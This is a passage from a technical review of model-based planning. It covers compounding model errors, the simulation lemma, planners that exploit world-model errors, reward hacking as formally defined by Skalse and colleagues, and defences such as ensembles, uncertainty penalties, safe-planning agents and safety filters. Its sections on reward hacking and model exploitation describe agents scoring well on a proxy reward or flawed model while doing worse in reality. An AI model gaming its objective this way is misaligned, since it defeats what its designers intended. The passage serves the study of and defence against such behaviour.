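These figures assume independent, bell-shaped errors. In a learned model, similar plans tend to share errors, which reduces the effective number of plans. Rare but very large errors do more harm. If one plan in 1,000 passes through a region where the model predicts far better outcomes than are realistic, a planner that draws 10 plans at random finds such a plan 1% of the time. A planner that draws 1,000 finds one 63% of the time, and one that draws 10,000 almost always does. More search then worsens both the prediction and the decision.

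### Errors that build up along a plan

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds the model its own predictions. Suppose that at every step the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state. After 10 steps, the predicted and true distributions still share at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of their probability. After 100 steps, they are guaranteed to share only about 37%.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, turns this into a bound on value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two environments that share the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces, over all states and actions. Then for every state and every policy,

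|V_real − V_model| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The last term grows with the square of the effective horizon, because a prediction can be wrong at any step and each mistake can eliminate all the remaining reward.

The standard proof adds another δ at every step without limit. With δ = 0.01, it would have misplaced 200% of the probability after 200 steps, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share that the two distributions still have in common, and obtained

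|V_real − V_model| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−δ))

The table compares the two bounds for a model with perfect rewards and δ = 0.01. The longest horizon is the one DreamerV3 uses for discounting.

| Effective horizon, which is also the highest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the tight bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In a driving version of their case, the model predicts that the car will stay in its lane and earn 1 point per step forever, but on the real road each step carries a 1% chance of an accident, after which the car earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, this 1% error per step makes the model predict a return of 100 when the true return is about 50.

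The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a planner also chooses the policy. The chosen policy can be worse than the best one by at most twice the bound, because the model's estimate can be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by up to the bound. At a horizon of 100, twice the tight bound is 99.5 points out of 100, so the guarantee rules out almost no loss. At a horizon of 10, the planner can lose at most about 1.7 points out of 10.

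Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, connect this bound with the number of plans a planner considers. If the planner may choose only from a certain set of policies, its loss is at most

(loss because the best policy is not in the set) + 2 × (largest gap between predicted and real value in the set)

Enlarging the set can only reduce the first term and increase the second. This resembles ordinary overfitting, in which a very flexible model fits the noise in its training data.

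Raising the discount factor γ, which lengthens the planning horizon, also enlarges the set of policies that are optimal under some possible set of transitions. With γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the transitions cannot change its choice. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment by Nan Jiang and colleagues on random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, whose true γ was 0.99. They learned each model from between 5 and 50 short recordings and planned in it with various discount factors. Intermediate values gave the best results in the real environment, and the best value rose as the data increased. Planning further ahead than this in a poor model made the agent perform worse, even though the true γ gave distant rewards substantial weight.

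### A ball that passes through the cup

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, measured how much planners overestimate how well their plans will work on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, walking, and making a humanoid stand. For each task, they trained networks on 500 recorded episodes and planned with the cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2 also uses. They then ran the same planner with the true simulator for comparison.

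The planner often overestimated its reward with the learned models but rarely with the true simulator. In four of the tasks, the overestimates were moderate and the reward was only slightly lower than with the simulator. In the humanoid task, the planner overestimated its reward at nearly every step. It found action sequences that made the humanoid float in mid-air in the model, and the real controller failed.

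The ball-in-cup task shows how a planner can find an error that ordinary testing misses. When Lutter and colleagues ran recorded actions through the learned model, the predicted ball bounced off the cup correctly. But when the planner searched for actions that would put the ball in the cup, it found some for which the predicted ball passed through the bottom. The model had learned the collision, but not for every approach. This happened more in tasks where two moving bodies touch, because the motion changes abruptly at contact. A crash is also a contact, so a car's planner might find a path on which the predicted car passes through the van.

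The ball-in-cup task also showed objective mismatch. Only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their prediction error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The exact path of the ball after a bounce hardly matters for catching it, as long as the ball cannot pass through the cup.

The standard defence against model exploitation is an ensemble of networks trained on the same recordings but with different starting weights and data order. In Lutter and colleagues' study, each simulated path ran through one network, and the planner averaged the predicted rewards over the networks. Ensembles doubled the reward of the simpler, deterministic models in the ball-in-cup task and raised it by up to 20% in other tasks, with little gain beyond five networks. But Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent model exploitation.

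Averaging is probably part of the reason. Suppose three of five networks predict that the ball can pass through the cup, so a tunnelling plan scores 1 in those three and 0 in the other two. Its average is 0.6, which beats a physically possible plan that scores 0.5 in all five. The networks do disagree where you would expect, such as when the walker's foot touches the floor, but averaging ignores the disagreement. Some later planners subtract a penalty for disagreement. This guards against the tunnelling plan but not against mistakes that all the networks share, which can happen when they are trained on the same recordings.

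### When the reward is wrong and when the model is wrong

A planner can also fail with a perfect model if the reward poorly represents what its designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Pan and colleagues' policy that parked cars on the slip road is an example. Reward hacking and model exploitation are closely related mathematically.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take a true reward and a proxy, which is the reward that the designers actually wrote. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

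J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π)

where J is the expected return. The two rewards therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders. If no such pair of policies exists, an agent that improves its proxy return can never make its true return worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition "canonical" and also "particularly strict".

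One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that is worth more to the owner.

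This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, and another tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The owner gets 1 point from the first policy and an average of half a point from the second. The proxy gives the first policy 0 points and the second an average of half a point, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. With two states and two actions, for instance, a policy consists of two probabilities and is a point in a square. Any small disc in the square is an open subset, but the four deterministic policies are the corners and contain none. On any set the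 theorem covers, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all of them the same return.

The proof relies on the return being linear in the reward. The return equals the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits to each pair. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some change in the visits raises one and lowers the other, and a small enough change of this kind stays inside an open set.

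### A reversed ranking caused by the model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, applies the same idea to world models. The reward now stays fixed, and the comparison is between the real environment and the model. A model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In the van example, π might be braking and π′ driving on. A planner cannot exploit an error common to all policies, like those Min and colleagues measured, but it can exploit an error of a point or two that reverses the ranking of two nearly equal policies.

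The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't carry over to transition models, for two reasons. First, the return is not linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose the car earns 1 point per step until it has an accident, and avoids one with probability p at each step. Its expected return is 1/(1 − γp), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.7 points, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 4.7. Second, rewards can be any numbers, so a proof can multiply them by −1 or add them together. Transition probabilities must be at least 0 and sum to 1, so multiplying them by −1 does not give a valid transition model.

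*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids both problems by treating the return as a function of the policy. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, whatever the transitions are, so it has a well-defined slope at every policy that gives each action some probability. The proof then considers the slopes of the real return and the predicted return at each point of the open subset:

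- If some change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, a small step in that direction and one in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks wrongly.
- If the two slopes point the same way everywhere in the open subset, the two returns rank all policies identically. Functions of this kind are so rigid that their behaviour in a small region determines their behaviour everywhere.

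These cases cover all the possibilities. On any set of policies with an open subset, a model is therefore exploitable unless its returns rank all policies in the same order as the real returns, or all policies have the same return in reality or in the model. Skalse and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case, because the argument requires only that the two return functions differ, whether the difference comes from the reward or the model.

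The reversals also occur among policies that a trained agent might follow, not only among bad or very random ones. The paper's theorem applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return and to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem does not cover purely deterministic policies, since there are only finitely many of them. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues had proved that a finite set of policies always allows a useful proxy that cannot be hacked, apart from a minor exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects. That paper also shows by example that the corresponding statement about models is false. In the example, one policy always earns 1 point per step, one always earns nothing, and one earns something in between, no matter how the transitions work. Every model therefore ranks the three correctly, and none is exploitable. The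 example shows that a guarantee is missing, not that a finite set of policies leads to reversals. The paper leaves open which conditions would provide such a guarantee.

They also prove that model exploitation can always be restated as reward hacking, but that the converse is false. For every pair of policies that a model ranks wrongly, there is a reward function that would reverse the same pair in the real environment. But if the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, errors about the next state cannot affect the ranking, while a wrong reward still can.

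### The safe horizon

A reversal worth a thousandth of a point hardly matters. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines a model as ε-exploitable only if some reversal exceeds ε on both sides, so that π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality and worse by more than ε in the model. If the tight simulation lemma limits the error in every policy's return to B, no reversal can be larger than B. With h for the effective horizon and perfect rewards, that limit is

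B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which the model is guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability (δ = 0.01). If the designers tolerate reversals of up to 1 point, the square root is √400 = 20 and the safe horizon H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11. The table gives H for larger reversals and for a model ten times as accurate.

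| Largest reversal tolerated (ε) | Safe horizon, δ = 0.01 | Safe horizon, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 33 |
| 5 | 25 | 74 |
| 10 | 37 | 106 |
| 50 | 100 | 250 |

At a horizon of 100, the 1% model excludes only reversals above about 50 points, half of the highest possible return. Excluding reversals above 1 point at that horizon would require a δ of about 0.0001. The paper also gives a simpler rule, √(ε/δ), which is always below the exact safe horizon and gives 10 instead of 11 in the first case. Under this rule, a model 100 times as accurate allows a horizon only about 10 times as long.

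The bound is tight, as a car choosing between two lanes shows. One lane is safe, and the other carries a 1% risk per step of an accident that ends all reward. If the model has learned the lanes the wrong way round, its accident probability for each lane is off by only one percentage point per step. But with γ = 0.99, a planner using the model chooses the lane worth about 50 points over the one worth 100.

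The formula gives the van almost no protection because the rewards in that example run from −100 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which multiplies every reversal by 101. A horizon of 11 therefore excludes only reversals above 101 points, and the collision penalty is at most 100. A larger collision penalty would weaken the guarantee further.

### What the theorems leave out

These results cover finite sets of states and actions. The paper leaves continuous states and actions, such as camera images and steering angles, to future work, along with agents that cannot observe the full state. The theorem also assumes that the model and the world share the same states, so the formula does not apply directly to MuZero, whose latent states need not correspond to real ones.

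δ is harder to deal with in practice because it is the largest error over all states and actions. Parmar's "representational risk" instead averages the same kind of error over the situations that the system meets. A model that represents a stopped van as open road has δ close to 1, no matter how accurate it is elsewhere, and the safe horizon falls to about 1 + ε. Engineers cannot measure a neural network's δ by testing the network on recordings, because the recordings may not include the worst state.

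The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In tests on small three-state environments at a horizon of 10, the largest reversal for one model with δ = 0.81 was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. For another model with a smaller δ of 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. A third model, with δ = 0.14, ranked all the tested policies correctly. The size of a model's error was therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do, which fits the evidence on objective mismatch.

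The theorem proves only that a reversal exists. A planner may never find it, because its search might never compare the two policies. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that a hackable proxy reward does not guarantee hacking. They add that policies with a low proxy return and a high true return are less worrying than the opposite, because an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to find them.

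*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) provides some direct evidence that planners do not always exploit their models' errors. Its planner takes a few action sequences proposed by a policy network and improves each one by gradient ascent on the return that the model predicts. Spieler and Behnke tested a version built on Dreamer, an earlier member of the DreamerV3 family, on Acrobot Swingup, in which a jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright. Over ten episodes for each of three training runs, the differences between predicted and actual returns were small, although gradient ascent might seem an efficient way to find the model's errors. They suggest that the 15-step horizon was short enough to keep the differences small, and that replanning at every step may have compensated for the model's inaccuracies.

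Replanning cannot be the whole explanation. In the ball-in-cup task, Lutter and colleagues' planner replanned up to 100 times a second, over a similar horizon of 19 steps, and still tried to push the ball through the cup. A new observation corrects the car's estimate of where it is, but the next plan still contains the model's error about the van.

Two other differences may matter more. Spieler and Behnke's planner considered 5 candidates, while Lutter and colleagues' planner drew 200. Under the independent-error assumption, the best of 5 equally good plans is overrated by about 1.2σ and the best of 200 by about 2.7σ. The pendulum also has nothing to collide with, and Lutter and colleagues saw the most exploitation where there were contacts. Spieler and Behnke tested a single task, on which their agent averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, and they note that models of other environments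 may be less accurate.

In their other experiments, however, longer horizons and more rounds of optimisation lowered performance in some tasks, possibly because the model was inaccurate beyond the horizon on which it had trained. They also studied Dog Run, a task with 38 action dimensions, using agents that plan only 3 steps ahead and rely on value networks beyond that. Agents earned less reward in episodes where their value networks disagreed more, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. These correlations don't prove that value errors caused the poor episodes, since an agent that stumbles also reaches unfamiliar states where its value estimates are less accurate.

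They then used value networks from an agent trained without planning to evaluate a much stronger agent's episodes. The networks gave nearly the same low value to every episode, whether it went well or badly. He and colleagues saw something similar in MuZero's early models. An underrated plan is harder to notice than an overrated one because the controller never tries it, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

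## How planners are kept where the model can be trusted

Engineers can limit how far ahead a planner looks and how many plans it compares. Spieler and Behnke's pendulum controller looked 15 steps ahead and compared 5 plans, and its predictions stayed close to what happened. Engineers can also estimate how uncertain the model is about each plan and lower the scores of uncertain plans, or train a separate model to predict danger and use it to rule plans out. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from simulated tasks.

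### Looking less far ahead

MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), by Michael Janner and colleagues, uses short lookahead in background planning. It picks a state from recordings of the real environment, simulates a few steps from there and trains the policy on those steps. Because each simulated sequence is short and starts from a real state, errors have little time to build up. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *COPlanner* that short sequences also limit how much planning the model can do.

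Arumugam and colleagues quote a bound by Nan Jiang and colleagues that shows both sides of this trade. Let h be the true effective horizon and k the shorter one used for planning, with rewards between 0 and 1. The bound on the loss then simplifies to

loss ≤ (h − k) + 2k²ε, where ε = √( log(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / p) / 2n )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of recorded samples for each state-action pair. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon k, and the bound holds with probability 1 − p. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and the second is the loss from errors in the model. If we ignore the slow growth of |Π|, the sum is smallest at k = 1/(4ε).

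With ε = 0.01, the best planning horizon is 25 steps. With about a sixth of the data, ε rises to 0.025 and the best horizon falls to 10 steps. In the van example with that horizon, when the car has to start braking, the collision counts for about 7 points and driving on earns about 9, so the car doesn't brake. The horizon that suits a poor model can therefore be too short for the task.

A perfect model doesn't remove this problem. *SafeDreamer* tests a planner that searches 15 steps ahead in the true simulator. The planner struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles because it had no estimate of costs beyond those 15 steps.

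Arumugam and colleagues also tried planning as though a fixed share of the agent's actions would be random. A plan that works only if every action is exactly right, like the one that slips a ball through the bottom of a cup, then loses much of its advantage. In their small random environments, assuming a moderate share of random actions gave the best results, and the best share fell as the amount of data increased.

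### Ensembles and the errors they share

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), by Kurtland Chua and colleagues, trains several networks that each predict a range of possible next states. The range within one network represents chance, such as a gust of wind. The disagreement between networks represents ignorance, which more data would reduce. Wang and colleagues measure it as the variance of the N predictions Tₙ around their mean μ:

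u(s,a) = Σₙ (Tₙ(s,a) − μ)² / (N − 1)

This works if networks that lack data in some region fill the gap in different ways. Each prediction is the truth plus an error b that all the networks share plus an error eₙ of its own. u misses b because b is also in the mean and cancels out. Suppose the car needs 2 metres more than it has to stop before the van, but five networks predict that it will stop 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 metres short of the van. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.7 metres, but the average is wrong by 7 metres.

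Predictors are more likely to make the same error when they share parts of a network. The version of COPlanner built on DreamerV3 has eight predictors, but all of them use the latent states of one world model. If that model's encoder leaves a stopped van out of the latent state, all eight can predict an open road.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Lutter and colleagues' planner averaged its networks' scores and ignored their disagreement. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each simulated step:

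r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The ball-in-cup example shows how the penalty changes the chosen plan. As before, three of five networks give the impossible plan a score of 1 and two give it 0, while all five give a familiar catch 0.5. The example now also includes a new catch that would really work, which the networks score at 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. In the table, u is the standard deviation of the five scores.

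| Plan | Mean score | u | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball passes through the cup | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| New catch | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Familiar catch | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks the impossible plan. With λ = 0.2 it picks the new catch, which is the best real option, and with λ = 1 it picks the familiar one. Only values of λ between about 0.13 and 0.32 lead to the best choice, and a designer who doesn't know the true scores can't work out that range.

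When the networks disagree by more than a set threshold, the model in MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, moves the agent to an absorbing state, which has a low reward and which the agent can never leave. A threshold of 0.3 would block the impossible plan and leave the new catch with its full 0.55, while a threshold of 0.1 would block both.

In theory, a large enough penalty guarantees that the predicted return won't exceed the real one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and u is at least the share of probability that the model misplaces at each step, subtracting γu/(1−γ) from the reward at every step is enough. Only errors along the simulated path matter, so a bad error in a state that the plan never visits does no harm. But with γ = 0.99 and u = 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward. Developers therefore tune the penalty weight λ by trial, and the guarantee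 no longer holds.

### Carrying uncertainty through MuZero's search

MuZero's search averages the values it finds and keeps no record of how uncertain they are. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added that record. Each simulation passes a variance up the tree along with its return:

Var = Σⱼ γ²ʲ Var[rⱼ] + γ²ᵀ Var[v]

The sum runs over the T predicted rewards on the path, and v is the value of the new node. The formula assumes independent errors, and Oren and colleagues give a looser one for dependent errors. At each node, the search then replaces Q in the PUCT score with Q + βσ, where σ is the average standard deviation over the simulations through that action.

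Because σ is the average of the simulations' standard deviations, it doesn't shrink as more simulations are run. This is the cautious choice when the simulations all share the model's errors. If each of 100 simulations has a standard deviation of 20 points, σ stays at 20, and with β = −1 a plan with an estimated value of 30 points scores 10.

Oren and colleagues judge how uncertain a prediction is by measuring how new the situation is. They either count visits to it or train a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, which it does badly on unfamiliar inputs. This avoids relying on disagreement between networks.

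With a positive β, the method makes the agent explore by sending it towards what it doesn't know. In Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves reaches the reward, ordinary MuZero was practically unable to find the reward, but the new version found it. Another MuZero agent used the same kind of uncertainty estimate but didn't carry it through the search. It succeeded in two of five training runs on a 40 × 40 grid and in none on a 50 × 50 grid. Searching therefore seems to improve the uncertainty estimate as well as the value estimate.

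Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for cautious planning, but their experiments only test exploration. Their MuZero agent also left out uncertainty about the next state, which is probably the kind that matters most for a car near a van. They had to train a separate policy prior for exploration, because the ordinary one can steer the search away from unknown actions. A cautious search might also need its own prior, because the ordinary one could steer it toward unknown actions.

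### Staying close to the recorded data

A planner can also check whether each predicted step resembles anything in the recordings. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, do this with an energy function E, a network whose output is low for familiar steps and high for unfamiliar ones. They add random noise to recorded steps and train the network so that the slope of E points from each noisy step back to the original. The planner then maximises

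Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − αE(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

On Half Cheetah, after five episodes of training, the planner without the energy term found actions with very high predicted rewards that did not appear in the real simulator. With the term, the predicted and actual rewards stayed close. When the term was added to a PETS ensemble trained for 300 episodes, the average return rose from 10,955 to 13,052. Both figures have standard deviations of about 2,800, so the gain is less certain than it looks. The term made no difference to the trained ensemble on three tasks with few action dimensions.

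Because E also takes the predicted next state as input, it can detect some errors on which an ensemble agrees. For example, it could flag a prediction that a ball is halfway through the bottom of a cup, because no recording contains such a state. But it wouldn't detect the error if the model represented the stopped van as open road. The predicted step would be a car moving along an empty lane, which is about the most common kind of step in the data.

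COPlanner applies caution when it trains a policy inside the model. At each simulated step, it draws a few candidate actions from the policy (five in most of the experiments), simulates several steps from each, and continues with the one that has the highest value of

Σr − α꜀Σu

where u is the ensemble's disagreement and α꜀ sets the weight of caution. A penalty like MOPO's lowers the reward once a simulated path has entered an uncertain region. COPlanner looks ahead and steers the path away before it gets there.

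### What caution costs

A planner that avoids unfamiliar states collects no data about them, so its model stays inaccurate there. Boney and colleagues' agent learned to run well on Half Cheetah in 20,000 steps, about 17 minutes of experience, but PETS overtook it later in training. They attribute this to their agent having no mechanism for exploration.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect by switching off parts of COPlanner. In the full version, the agent is cautious inside the model, where it subtracts the uncertainty from the score, and explores in the real environment, where it adds the uncertainty instead. This improved on MBPO's final performance by 16.9% on one set of simulated control tasks and by 32.8% on another. Exploration alone also improved performance on every task tested, while caution alone improved it less. On one camera-based task, learning was slower at first, and on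 another, where rewards are rare, one training run failed to learn a useful policy.

COPlanner's exploration seems hard to apply to a real car because it deliberately seeks out states where the model predicts a high reward but the prediction is uncertain. On a public road, one of those states might be the gap beside a van. Such states could be explored in simulation, or with a real car on a closed track.

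Uncertainty penalties also measure how unfamiliar an action is, and unfamiliar actions aren't always dangerous. Suppose the recordings contain much ordinary driving and very little hard braking. The networks all predict −40 points for holding speed. Their predictions for hard braking average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 60. With λ = 1, braking scores −50, so the planner holds its speed. MOReL's threshold could have the same effect by making hard braking lead to the absorbing state. These defences assume that the recordings contain a safe way out of every situation, and that assumption is most doubtful in emergencies.

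### Predicting danger separately from reward

A planner can deal with danger more directly if its model predicts a safety cost alongside the reward. In SafeDreamer, which extends DreamerV3, the world model predicts a cost for each simulated step, and a second value network, called the cost critic, estimates the costs after the last simulated step. The planning version works like the cross-entropy planner in V-JEPA 2, but it ranks by reward only the candidate plans that stay under the cost limit. If too few do, it ranks all the plans by predicted cost, lowest first.

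A planner with a safety cost limit of zero would reject every plan, because the learned cost model predicts a small positive cost even in a completely safe state. The researchers set the limit at 2 per episode for tasks with camera input. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that allows an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step, so a tiny error in the cost model can determine whether any plan passes.

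The results are good, but all come from simulators. In a racing game where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, SafeDreamer earned a reward of 763 with a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 earned 775 with a cost of 580. On a harder racetrack with barriers, SafeDreamer gave up more reward, earning 25.3 against 32.2, but cut the cost from 56.4 to 0.43. These figures come from the version that trains a policy in the world model and doesn't plan while driving.

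In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the same version reached its destination in all ten test drives, against 72% for an ordinary agent with penalties in its reward. It averaged 2.2 steps per drive in which the car had hit something or left the road, so some drives that count as successes included these failures. The researchers trained and tested it on the same stretch of road, changing only the positions of the other vehicles.

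### Safety limits inside a tree search

Parthasarathy and colleagues use their safety critic to cut branches from the tree. When the search reaches a new node after t steps, it adds up the cost so far and the critic's prediction for each possible next action, and it drops the action if

cost so far + γᵗ × predicted future cost > limit

The critic is an ensemble, and the search treats disagreement among its networks in the opposite way to MOPO. If they disagree by more than a threshold, the search ignores their prediction and keeps the branch. With a strict threshold of 0.1, the search ignored most of the critic's warnings and the agent exceeded its cost limit, but with a threshold of 0.5 the agent stayed within the limit.

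In the main test of C-MCTS, a simulated rover collects rocks with a limited budget for sensor readings. C-MCTS reached a reward of 11.0 with 1,024 simulations per decision, while an earlier method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during the search reached 9.83 with about a million. The danger in this test is using up the sensor readings, so the result is better evidence about efficiency than about safety. The researchers also trained the critic in simulators that overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor. The agent was less safe when the maximum error was 32.5% than when it was 11.7%.

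Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, limit the probability of failure, which is easier to relate to a safety requirement than a total cost. Their network resembles MuZero's prediction network f, with a third output for the probability that the agent will fail at some point from here on. As the search returns up the tree, it combines the probability p of failing at this step with the probability p′ of failing later:

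F = p + (1 − p)p′

If an action has a 0.5% chance of failing now and a 2% chance of failing later, its total chance of failure, F, is about 2.5%. The search applies the PUCT rule only to actions whose F is under the limit. It leaves failure out of the value estimate Q, which avoids MuZero's problem with huge penalties.

Sometimes no action meets the limit, so a method from conformal prediction adjusts the limit during the search. If the latest action's F is above the limit, the limit rises by η(1 − Δ₀), and otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀, where Δ₀ is the target failure rate and η is a step size. The limit also stays high enough for at least one action to qualify. The table gives the failure rate and average return over 100 simulated runs, with this adjustment and with a fixed limit.

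| Task | Target failure rate | Adjusted limit | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position with a noisy sensor | 1% | 1%, return 13.07 | 66%, return 27.47 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 1% | 0%, return −0.74 | 3%, return −1.00 |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5%, return 2.62 | 69%, return 6.18 |

A limit that can rise is safer than a fixed one, because a fixed limit gives the search no basis for choosing once every action exceeds it. This probably explains the high failure rates in the first and third tasks. The weakness of a rising limit is that the search continues even when every action is dangerous.

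The tests are also too small to support strong claims about safety. Even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, three times the target failure rate for avoiding aircraft. C-MCTS and ConstrainedZero search in a supplied simulator and use learning to estimate costs, failures and values, so their results don't show how the same limits would work in a tree of MuZero's latent states.

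### Choosing between the planner and the policy

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) combines several of these defences in one agent, SPOWL. It has a value-equivalent world model, looks only three steps ahead, uses ensembles to predict cost, and trains a cautious policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

The first attempt used fixed cost limits. Low limits stopped the agent from learning, because its early policy was unsafe and the planner rejected almost every plan for its high predicted cost. High limits led to many violations. Counting only the cost within the three simulated steps let the agent learn faster, but even a limit of 1 would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

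SPOWL therefore takes its limits from the policy. At each decision, it simulates a batch of plans that follow the policy and calculates their average reward and average cost. It keeps only plans, from the policy or from random variations, with at least the average reward and no more than the average cost. After the search, it carries out the planned action only if the value networks predict at least as much reward as for the policy's own action, and no more cost. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action. In the tests, over 60% of the actions came from the planner.

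The rule assumes that the policy is already reasonably safe, since a plan passes if it is no worse than the policy. It also relies on an ensemble of cost networks. When Latyshev and colleagues trained these networks towards the lowest estimate in the ensemble, the agent committed dangerous violations. Training towards the highest made the agent overestimate costs and perform worse, so they used the average.

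The experiments compared SPOWL with other agents on seven simulated tasks, in which a robot reaches targets, pushes a box or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. The table gives the reward and the cost per episode after 5 million training steps. TD-MPC2, which SPOWL is based on, ignores safety.

| Robot and task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach targets | 26.9, cost 1.5 | 12.0, cost 10.3 | 27.5, cost 52.3 |
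| Point, reach targets, more hazards | 13.7, cost 4.8 | 5.2, cost 0 | 27.4, cost 179.0 |
| Point, push a box | 18.7, cost 1.8 | 12.5, cost 7.3 | 20.8, cost 34.2 |
| Point, press buttons | 10.0, cost 5.4 | 0.1, cost 0.3 | 33.4, cost 103.3 |
| Car, reach targets | 31.3, cost 1.0 | 6.6, cost 0 | 34.8, cost 51.2 |
| Dog-like robot, reach targets | 19.0, cost 0.3 | 1.1, cost 0 | 27.9, cost 72.6 |
| Ant-like robot, reach targets | 38.9, cost 2.0 | 0.2, cost 0 | 61.0, cost 70.9 |

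SPOWL kept most of TD-MPC2's reward in five of the seven tasks at a small fraction of its safety cost. SafeDreamer had a lower cost in five, but in several of those it hardly did the task, which makes a low cost easy to achieve. The comparison is probably unfair to SafeDreamer. Its developers reported rewards matching DreamerV3's at almost no cost on two of these tasks, with camera images as input, whereas Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent sensor readings. On the ant task, SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's episodes can end sooner.

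The table shows the costs of the finished agents. While learning the first task, SPOWL had an average cost of 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over the 5 million steps, compared with about 257,500 for TD-MPC2. Latyshev and colleagues call these early violations SPOWL's most notable limitation and say they are working on reducing them.

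## How safety filters check actions inside a learned model

A safety filter checks each action after the planner chooses it and before the machine carries it out. It lets most actions through and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. The same filter can check actions from a tree search, a policy network or a human driver, because it needs only the current state and the proposed action.

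### Filtering with a known model

Suppose the car's filter has exact measurements of its speed and of the gap to the van, and a known model f that gives the next state. Engineers first write a margin function ℓ(s) that is negative in every failure state. For the van, ℓ can be the gap in metres. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, then assigns each state a safety value V(s). This is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as safely as it can from now on. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

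V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s,a)) }

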